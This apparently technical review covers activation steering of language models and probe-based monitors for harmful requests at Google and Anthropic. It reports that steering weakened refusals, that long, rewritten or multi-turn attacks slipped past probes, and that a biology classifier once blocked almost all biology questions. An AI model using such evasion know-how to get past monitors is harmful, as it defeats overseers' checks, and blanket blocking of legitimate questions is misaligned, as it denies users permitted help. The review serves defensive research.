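Jafari and colleagues trained the matrices on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the other. The model receives the target concept along with the instruction, so MetaSteer is close to prompting a model that has been trained further to follow such requests.

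On AxBench, MetaSteer beat prompting in all six models tested. The score rose from 1.32 to 1.55 out of 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3-4B. In five of the models, however, the answers followed the original instruction less well than with prompting. MetaSteer also beat the best reference method in all six models on a test of steering towards a particular language, but results on personality traits were nearly equal.

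None of these scores compares MetaSteer directly with a fixed vector. Wu and colleagues had found that prompting beat every steering method on AxBench, so MetaSteer probably has an advantage over a fixed vector, but the size of that advantage is unknown. It might also come from the large training set or the use of many layers rather than from the changing direction.

For 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues measured the cosine between MetaSteer's average effect on the activations and a difference-of-means vector. The cosine was higher for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes in how a text develops an argument. They acknowledge that a low cosine does not rule out a different fixed direction that works. Averaging also hides any variation between inputs, so the cosine between the effect on each input and the average effect would be more informative.

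The MetaSteer study tested transfer more widely than most steering studies. AxBench tested new concepts but is fairly close to the training data, which came from the same researchers as the benchmark. Two economic games were much further away. The study steered models towards five emotions in three roles and checked whether their offers and decisions shifted in the same direction as people's do. A match earned two points and an ambiguous shift one, for a maximum of 30. MetaSteer averaged 17.8 across the six models, compared with 15.2 for the reference method. Coin tosses would average 15, so this is weak evidence of control far from the training data. In branching social scenarios, MetaSteer raised the main score in five of the six models, by 3.6 to 5.6 points out of 100.

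The intervention also weakened refusals in some contexts when Jafari and colleagues split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a risky concept to steer towards. An intervention that transfers to concepts it wasn't trained on can also transfer to harmful ones.

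## Steering along curved paths instead of straight lines

A mixture of factor analyzers divides activation space into separate regions, each with its own directions. A direction can also change gradually if the activations that represent a concept lie along a curve. Any short stretch of the curve is nearly straight, so a fixed vector works well there, but the same vector leads away from the curve as it bends further along.

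### A circle of weekdays

Language models represent the days of the week roughly in a circle. On a circle of radius 1, a straight step of 0.1 along the tangent ends only 0.005 outside the circle. A step ten times as long ends 0.41 outside it, about 80 times as far.

The direction for "one day later" also turns, by 51 degrees from each day to the next. If Monday is at (1, 0), the step to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Friday moves it back towards Thursday, because the correct step, to Saturday, points 154 degrees away from this one. Friday is an anti-steerable input for this vector, even though the circle is smooth.

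A straight path between days far apart on the circle cuts through its middle. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is only 0.10 from the circle and much closer to those two days than to any other. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is 0.78 from the circle. Its distances from the seven days range only from 0.81 to 1.22, so it does not clearly represent any of them.

### From one day to another

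*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations across questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, one for each day. To steer from one day to another, they moved the activation through 50 points along either the curve or a straight line and recorded the model's probabilities at each point.

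Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent. Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones. For two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the distance

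−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

which is 0 if p and q are identical. They accumulated the distance from each steered output to the nearest point on a curve fitted to normal outputs. The straight path's total was 2.6 to 3 times the curved path's on four tasks, which involved weekdays, months, letters and ages.

The design favours the curved path because the curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", as expected. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more informative test in the other direction. They started from a sequence of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path followed the curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. The search was not set up to follow the curve, but it was confined to dimensions that the researchers had used to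 fit the curve.

The curved path and the straight line end at the same activation, so the curve doesn't help a developer who only wants to change "Monday" to "Thursday", but it matters to one who wants to stop partway.

### A rerun with weaker steering

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same four tasks and added their own method. They treat every path as the shortest one under some definition of distance. The shortest path is a straight line if all directions count equally, but it may bend if distance depends on how much the model's output changes. They trained a small network to approximate this output-based distance, so their method doesn't need labelled averages or prior knowledge that weekdays form a cycle.

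The table shows how far the outputs strayed from normal ones. Lower is better.

| Task | Straight line | Labelled curve | Learned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The labelled curve, the method of Wurgaft and colleagues, scored almost the same on naturalness as the straight line, but neither steered the model well. For weekdays, the target day was the most likely answer at the end of only 29% of the paths. A path that hardly changes the output will score well on naturalness whatever its shape, so the near tie is weak evidence about the effect of curvature.

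Steering with the learned distance produced much more natural outputs on weekdays and months but less natural ones on letters and ages. It also put more probability on the target in every task. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because their method replaced all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the other two changed only a 64-dimensional part of it. They did not test steering along a straight line in the full space, so the improvement can't be attributed to the path's curve.

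### Halfway between 300 and 700

Numbers offer a cleaner test, because a model's predictions can be compared with a known distribution. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. They repeated this with means from 300 to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100, and found that the activations lay along a curved path.

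They then steered from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming to stop at 500. Steering along the straight path centred the predictions on 500 but spread them much too widely. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the distributions at 300 and 700 would also have a mean of 500, but its standard deviation would be 224.

The model can also predict a wide spread without steering, however. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Steering along the straight path may therefore lead to a state that resembles uncertainty, which would still be the wrong result for someone who wanted to change only the mean.

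Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes to tell neighbouring means apart. A probe trained on 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve, but this could happen even if the activations lay on a straight line, because a threshold between 300 and 350 would put both 400 and 450 on the same side. The cosines between probes changed smoothly as the mean changed, which is better evidence that the direction turns because cosines do not depend on thresholds.

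### How Curveball steering bends a step

Researchers can use the order of weekdays or numbers to draw the curve. *Curveball Steering* uses kernel PCA to try to follow curved structure without such an order, for behaviours such as power-seeking and traits such as rudeness.

Ordinary PCA finds the straight axes along which data vary most. Kernel PCA does the same after adding products of the original entries to each activation. For an activation with two entries, the quadratic version works with the list

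(x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, 1)

An axis that is straight in the coordinates of this list can be curved in the coordinates x₁ and x₂. Activations in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 entries, so the full list would have about 2.1 million. Kernel PCA works without computing the list, because the dot product of the lists for two activations x and y equals (x·y + 1)². The study used quadratic and cubic versions and kept the 20 main axes, which gives each activation 20 new coordinates, z.

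To steer, the method averages z over the positive examples and over the negative ones, and takes the direction ẑ from the negative average to the positive one. It then adds αẑ to the current activation's coordinates and converts the result back into an activation.

Converting back is the hard part, because most points in the new coordinates do not correspond exactly to any activation. For synthetic data, the study took a weighted average of training activations, giving the most weight to those with similar coordinates. For language models, it describes a form of regression. Twenty coordinates also can't hold everything in the original activation, so the method adds back whatever the conversion loses. If B is the conversion back, the steered activation is

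x + B(z + αẑ) − B(z)

The step depends on where x is, even when the change in the new coordinates is the same. Suppose the activations lie on the curve (t, t²) and one of the new coordinates equals t. Adding 1 to that coordinate moves (1, 1) to (2, 4), a step of (1, 3), but moves (−1, 1) to (0, 0), a step of (1, −1).

The method worked as intended on artificial data placed on spheres. It performed about as well as a fixed vector on gently curved spheres, and stayed much closer to the surface than the fixed vector did on sharply curved ones.

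### Mixed results on real models

The study compared Curveball steering with a difference-of-means vector in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. For the first four concepts, the table gives the percentage-point increase in the probability of the intended multiple-choice answer. For the rest, it gives the increase in a judge's score, out of 100, for how strongly free text showed the trait.

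| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

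Curveball steering beat linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, lost in five and tied in one. Its advantage was clear on multiple choice, where it won seven of eight. On free text it won only three of eight, and on Llama it produced less than a third as much rudeness and about half as much humour as linear steering. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong.

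Linear steering barely affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but worked well on Phi's free text. Curvature could explain this, but so could a poor choice of layer, since the study used only one layer per model. Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer can differ greatly between concepts.

The table also omits text quality. If a curved path keeps activations in regions where the model normally operates, its main benefit should be more coherent writing when the trait is equally strong. A judge that scores only rudeness can't detect that benefit.

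### Clusters that prefer different vectors

To explain why a curved method might help, the study looked for groups of inputs that needed different vectors. It clustered the activations of the corrigibility dataset's negative examples, in which the model resists correction, and computed the difference of means between each cluster and its matching positive examples. The resulting vectors pointed well away from the overall vector and formed groups of their own.

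This looks like direct evidence for local directions, but the dataset's format could produce the same pattern. Each question has two options, A and B, in shuffled order, so the positive answer is A in some pairs and B in others. If the activations reflect the answer's letter, one cluster could consist mainly of A answers and another of B answers.

Suppose the step towards corrigibility is always (1, 0), and changing the letter from A to B adds (0, 2). The vector is then (1, 2) for negative examples with answer A and (1, −2) for those with answer B. These vectors are 127 degrees apart, even though corrigibility has one global direction, which the overall average recovers exactly.

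Across the other concepts in the study, the same analysis generally gave clearer clusters for multiple-choice behaviours than for free-text traits, which have no answer letters. This fits the explanation based on format but does not prove it. Computing the vectors separately for each letter would settle the question.

In the case the study examined most closely, corrigibility in Llama, linear steering beat Curveball by 21 points to 17, so the clusters did not lead to better steering there either.

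### A ratio that depends on the units

The study also offers a more general argument that activation space is not flat. It trained several autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code z and then reconstruct the activation with a decoder f. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, it measured two distances:

- the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path between the two codes, measured by how far the decoded activation moves along the way
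- the straight-line distance between the codes, |z₁ − z₂|.

It divided the first by the second and treated ratios different from 1 as evidence against linearity.

That conclusion does not follow, because the first distance is in units of activation and the second is in units of the code, whose scale is an arbitrary result of training. For example, the decoder f(z) = 5z maps the codes onto a straight line. Moving from z = 0 to z = 1 moves the activation by 5, so the ratio is 5 even though the path has no curvature.

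Differences between ratios don't prove that activations follow a curved path. With the decoder f(z) = z², each activation is a single number, so all activations lie on a straight line. The ratio is still 3 between z = 1 and z = 2, and 5 between z = 2 and z = 3. The study's measure also lengthens paths through regions where its autoencoders disagree, so a shortage of data could raise the ratio too.

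A better test would divide the length of the decoded path by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations, |f(z₁) − f(z₂)|. Both would then be in the same units, and a ratio of 1 would mean the path is straight. On the circle of weekdays, this ratio is 1.03 between Monday and Tuesday and 1.38 between Monday and Thursday.

A concept may have a global direction even if the curvature has been measured correctly. On the surface of a globe, for example, a linear probe can read any point's height relative to the plane of the equator, but moving a point straight up takes it off the surface. A concept on a curved surface may therefore be easy to monitor with one direction but hard to steer with one vector.

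### When curved and straight paths coincide

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied paths between personas. They gave each of three models (7 to 8 billion parameters) about 2,000 character descriptions and averaged every character's activations over 40 questions. They linked each character to its nearest neighbours. A curved path between two characters follows these links through other characters, with the corners smoothed out.

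The benefit of the curved path depended on how far it departed from the straight one. The table shows how consistent Llama's answers were with one another at points along each path. Higher scores are better.

| Pairs of personas | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least departure | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Quarter with the most departure | 0.58 | 0.72 |

For the second group, consistency on the straight path fell from 0.72 at either end to 0.43 halfway, compared with 0.66 on the curved path. One pair of personas was a paediatrician who avoids conflict and a trial lawyer who seeks it. When asked about criticism from a colleague, the persona halfway along the straight path both welcomed the criticism and strongly disagreed with it. On the curved path, the halfway persona calmly accepted the valid points and asked for a later meeting to present its side. Human raters also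 found the curved path's dialogues more natural, rating them 3.82 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for the straight path.

Some of this improvement may come from the path passing close to real characters. When Xu and colleagues followed the links without smoothing them, consistency for the most curved pairs was already 0.67. A path made of real characters is likely to give coherent answers at each point, but those characters may not be true blends of the two endpoints.

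They recommend the curved path when the geodesic distance is more than 1.2 times the straight-line distance, which was true of about 60% of random pairs. This ratio has a similar problem with units. Their geodesic distance gives more weight to steps in directions where few characters vary, but their straight-line distance does not. In a flat cloud with a variance of 0.25 in every direction, this weighting alone would give a ratio of about 2. The ratio can still rank pairs, and the steering results suggest that the ranking is useful, but 1.2 is not a general threshold for curvature.

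How directions are weighted also matters, separately from curvature. The researchers tested how often distances between activations correctly predicted which of two characters behaved more like a third. In Llama, plain straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and their geodesic distance 68.2%. A straight-line distance that accounted for how much activations vary along each direction was right 64.3% of the time, which is more than a third of the improvement from plain to geodesic distance.

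### Changing an activation's length

A straight path between two activations of equal length passes through shorter ones. If the two are 120 degrees apart, the activation halfway between them is half as long. Adding a steering vector, by contrast, often makes the activation longer. Some researchers have therefore proposed rotating activations towards the concept while keeping their length fixed, so that they move along the surface of a sphere.

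*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested the reasoning behind this in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Activations did not lie on a sphere, since their lengths typically varied by 10% to 15% in the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models and by much more in the Gemma models. But the concepts seemed to be encoded in the angle. Probes worked about as well after the researchers rescaled every activation to the same length, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

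When steering was strong, lengthening the activation damaged fluency less than keeping its original length at the same angle. Rescaling the result of ordinary linear steering back to the original length also made the text worse. When steering was weak, slightly shortening the activation tended to make the text express the concept better, with little effect on fluency.

The study suggests that a longer activation has more room for both the concept and the rest of the context. A simpler explanation may be that later layers overwrite a longer activation less. As with steering towards a region's centre, the next component receives the same input whatever the activation's length, but the outputs of later layers change a short activation more than a long one.

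In either case, a developer chooses both the angle and the length, which the usual strength α changes together. A fair comparison of curved and straight paths would match both. Length probably does not explain most of the benefit in the persona study, because a path that rotated between the endpoints scored only 0.60 for consistency on the most curved pairs, close to the straight path's 0.58.

### Traits without a known order

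The case for curved steering is strongest for concepts with a known order or cycle. Researchers know that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, so they can check whether activations and outputs follow that order. Wurgaft and colleagues chose their tasks partly for this reason. They leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work and say the geometry of these concepts may be harder to infer from behaviour.

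Honesty is harder to test because most datasets label answers only as honest or dishonest. A straight line and any number of curves can pass through the averages of these two groups. To find out whether honesty is curved, researchers would need examples of intermediate degrees, such as answers that are misleading but literally true, and would check whether they fall on the straight line between the extremes. Unlike with days of the week, they would also have to decide whether a misleading answer is a milder form of lying or a different behaviour.

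A direction for honesty that changes between tasks or conversations is also different from a curved scale of honesty. The scale could be straight within each context but point in a different direction in each one. Following a curve from "dishonest" to "honest" in one context would then not help in another.

A fixed vector remains a reasonable starting point for steering traits. Beaglehole and colleagues steered hundreds of moods, personas and other concepts with one vector per layer, and linear steering was competitive on free text in the Curveball study. A curved method's success could count as evidence that the trait itself is curved only if the method beat a well-tuned fixed vector on new inputs when both produced the trait equally strongly and could change the same share of the activation.

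## Probes for harmful requests, from benchmarks to Gemini

Curved paths matter less for monitoring than for steering, but a monitor's score must still mean the same thing on new inputs as on its calibration data. Probes for harmful requests show how hard this is. They have scored nearly perfectly on benchmarks for years, and Google and Anthropic now run them on real users' prompts.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the usual method on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and fitted a support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, finds a boundary between two groups. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets used in training, but according to the paper's summary, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

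### What an accuracy near zero means

The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the largest model in each family.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
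| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Dolly contains only benign prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. A probe that labeled every prompt benign would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two, which is close to what happened. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, an accuracy near zero would mean that the probe separated the two classes but reversed the labels. It doesn't show that on a test set with only harmful prompts. With equal numbers of prompts from Dolly and AdvBench, the Llama probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions would be 47.5% accurate, roughly the 50%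 expected of an uninformative probe.

A probe could miss nearly every harmful prompt because its scores are reversed or because its threshold is displaced. With reversed scores, most of Dolly's benign prompts would also have been labeled harmful, but the probes classified at least 79% of them correctly. A displaced threshold, as in the earlier example with two regions, fits these results better.

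A threshold that is too high does not fully explain these results. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's benign ones. If the threshold were merely too high, the probe would still flag a larger share of the harmful prompts. Either the datasets differ in their offsets or the probe has lost some of its ability to rank prompts. AUROC would help to settle this, but the published accuracies barely constrain it. For the Llama probe on Dolly and AdvBench, they are compatible with any AUROC from about 0 to 0.95, because they do not depend on how the many prompts below the threshold rank against one another.

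### Phrasing and alarming words

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface features of the datasets. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, so a classifier can do well on the benchmark without any understanding of harm, though this does not prove that the probes worked the same way.

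A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded some of them to remove the typical instruction patterns, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Much of what the probes had detected was therefore the typical phrasing of harmful requests in these datasets.

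Individual words also affected the probes' output. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The rewording test probably overstates the role of instruction patterns, because rewording removed odd English along with the pattern. GPT-4o had to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, so some of its sentences were odd but still close to the harmful version.

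When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could evidently recognize harm, but training a probe on one benign and one harmful dataset does not favor that information over differences in phrasing. The probes therefore failed mainly because of their calibration data, which leaves open whether harm has a global direction. Asking a model about safety may also change what its activations contain, as Poulis and colleagues found for truth.

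### Seven kinds of harm in Olmo

Harm may also be too broad a category for one direction to represent. Experiments on Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training, compared difference-of-means vectors for seven kinds of harm. The vectors for violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime lay close together. The vector for privacy violations was furthest from the rest, and those for discrimination and hate speech fell in between. The seven vectors shared a good deal of structure, but they did not merge into a single direction at any point in training.

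Some of the shared structure may come from the datasets. All seven vectors ran from an average of Alpaca prompts to an average of BeaverTails prompts, so any difference in style between the two datasets would appear in every vector. The grouping was also partly visible before training, when the model's weights were random and its activations could reflect little more than the words and form of a prompt. AUROC on familiar data was already close to 1 at that point.

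The harder test used harmful prompts alongside the innocent versions that Wang and colleagues had made. AUROC started near chance and mostly rose as training went on, so the trained model's directions carried some information about harm beyond phrasing. Wang and colleagues found many false alarms, which is compatible with this result because a probe can rank prompts well and still have the wrong threshold.

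### Training a probe for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's input. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests for help with legitimate security work and ordinary coding.

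The training data included harmless examples that resemble attacks much more closely than Alpaca's do. Some were security questions, such as how a well-known breach had happened, and others were conversations that seemed to be heading towards an attack but never reached one. The data also contained ordinary requests and short attacks, and the researchers used only these two types to set the thresholds. They minimized a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

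The test included every type of data used in training and added very long prompts, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and attacks that a language model had rewritten. The long prompts consisted mostly of public code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones had an attack request inserted at the start, near the end or at the very end. The ordinary requests in the test were about coding, whereas those used to set the thresholds were not.

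### How averaging dilutes a harmful passage

The simplest design scores each of a prompt's n tokens with one linear probe and takes the mean:

score = (1/n) × sum over tokens j of w·xⱼ

Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, the tokens of a 50-token harmful passage score 4, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (50 × 4 − 50 × 1)/100 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is

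(50 × 4 − 899,950 × 1)/900,000 ≈ −0.9997

A prompt with no harmful passage would score −1, which is almost the same. With these numbers, the probe would miss the passage in any prompt of 250 tokens or more.

The direction has not changed in this example, because w still scores every harmful token higher than every ordinary one. The probe fails because of aggregation, the way it combines the scores. In the Gemini study, the mean probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

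Another design in the study shows that aggregation was at fault there too. It learns w in the same way, but in use it keeps a moving average of the token scores and takes the highest value that the average reaches:

mⱼ = 0.5 × w·xⱼ + 0.5 × mⱼ₋₁

This version missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so directions learned from short prompts still responded to harmful passages in very long ones. But false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%.

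### Looking for the strongest evidence

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives yⱼ, and then computes

score = sum over heads of [sum over j of exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ)] / [sum over j of exp(q·yⱼ)]

Each head has its own q, which sets a token's weight, and its own v, which sets what the token contributes. Learned weights reduce the dilution, but it still grows with prompt length. If each harmful token had 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50-token passage would hold 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.8% in a prompt of 900,000. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

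Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum, so that each head uses only its highest-scoring token:

score = sum over heads of [maximum over j of v·yⱼ]

Taking the maximum over tokens keeps extra text from diluting a probe's score, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each ordinary token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probe would wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. The standard MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with twice as many heads flagged 82% of those harmless prompts.

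The rolling design is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

score = maximum over windows of [sum of αⱼ(v·yⱼ)] / [sum of αⱼ]

Here αⱼ is the attention weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens in the window. A single high-scoring token is less likely to trigger this probe, because its neighbours usually lower the average. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers chose it for further experiments.

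### Errors by type of input

The table compares four probes trained only on short prompts, an attention probe trained on both short and long prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify each prompt. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Input | Mean | Moving average | Attention | Rolling | Attention, long training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | | |
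| Short | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Long | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten by a model | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
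| Security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 19.7 |
| **Weighted test error** | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 2.04 |

Better aggregation solved most of the problem with long prompts, but not the other problems. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of the rewritten ones. The moving average caught far more of both, but it also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, so it was detecting little more than the topic. These failures could involve a concept direction that changes across activation space, a concept that the model does not represent, or too little training data, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

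Small differences in the row for security conversations mean little. Every rate in that row is a multiple of 1/61, so the test set probably contains only 61 conversations, and each error adds 1.6 percentage points.

More varied training data also helped. Adding long prompts cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3% and its weighted error from 3.53% to 2.38%, the lowest of any probe in the study. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. A better probe design achieved nearly the same result when trained only on short prompts. The training set may have had too few attacks over several turns, since it contained only 41.

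Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest validation error. This usually lowered the test error by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run. The choice of how to aggregate mattered much more, with a gap of 3.9 points between the mean probe and the best design.

In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe, although the paper says in places that its best probes outperform language models. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Adaptive attacks, in which people keep changing their prompts until one gets past the defence, remain an unsolved problem for both probes and language models.

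### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade combines the low compute use of a probe with the accuracy of a language model. It sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to classify.

The best cascade combining the rolling probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every prompt. It passed about 8% of cases to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The smaller figure fits the cost better, unless the prompts passed on were unusually short. The researchers found the best cascade by comparing thresholds on the test data, so its result is slightly optimistic.

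A cascade can correct a probe's errors only on prompts with uncertain scores. In the dilution example, the long prompt with a harmful passage scores −0.9997, which marks it as safe with high confidence. If the language model classified only prompts that scored between −0.5 and 0.5, it would never receive this one. A direction that reverses in some region of activation space would cause the same problem, because the probe would give confident but wrong scores there. The probe therefore still has to generalize, even when a much better classifier handles the uncertain cases.

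### Probes in use at Google and Anthropic

Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment, but they do not say which probe design or thresholds Google chose.

Anthropic has published more detail about its own system, which targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that uses activations from all of the model's layers to screen every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also checks the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic reports that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation.

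This probe also relies on aggregation. In training, it averages its scores over the last 16 tokens, so one stray token cannot get a whole exchange flagged. The training labels apply to entire exchanges, and two exchanges may share the same innocent opening although only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training loss at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss. Probes without the averaging and weighting miss more attacks.

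The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which resembles the problem with alarming words. But the probe and a classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did, so combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

Anthropic has since extended its probes to cyber misuse, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote at the time that Anthropic might also begin to block malicious traffic in real time, which would somewhat hinder legitimate security research. According to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also relied on probes to monitor that model for cyber misuse.

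### Thresholds when traffic changes

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Moving from WildChat to Anthropic's traffic happened to reduce refusals, but it could as easily have increased them.

To measure such effects, Anthropic ran the new system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system's decisions do not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The paper credits a staff member with monitoring the classifiers on real traffic, but does not explain how often anyone checks the thresholds or what would lead Anthropic to change them. Kramár and colleagues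 set their thresholds on validation data and describe no procedure for updating them after deployment.

False alarms are the easier problem to notice, because users complain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an effort to reduce them. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it on new data, Anthropic reported that in its own tests the classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions. This took more than moving a threshold, because the new classifier had to distinguish more finely between harmless and dangerous biology. Anthropic does not say whether the classifier includes a probe.

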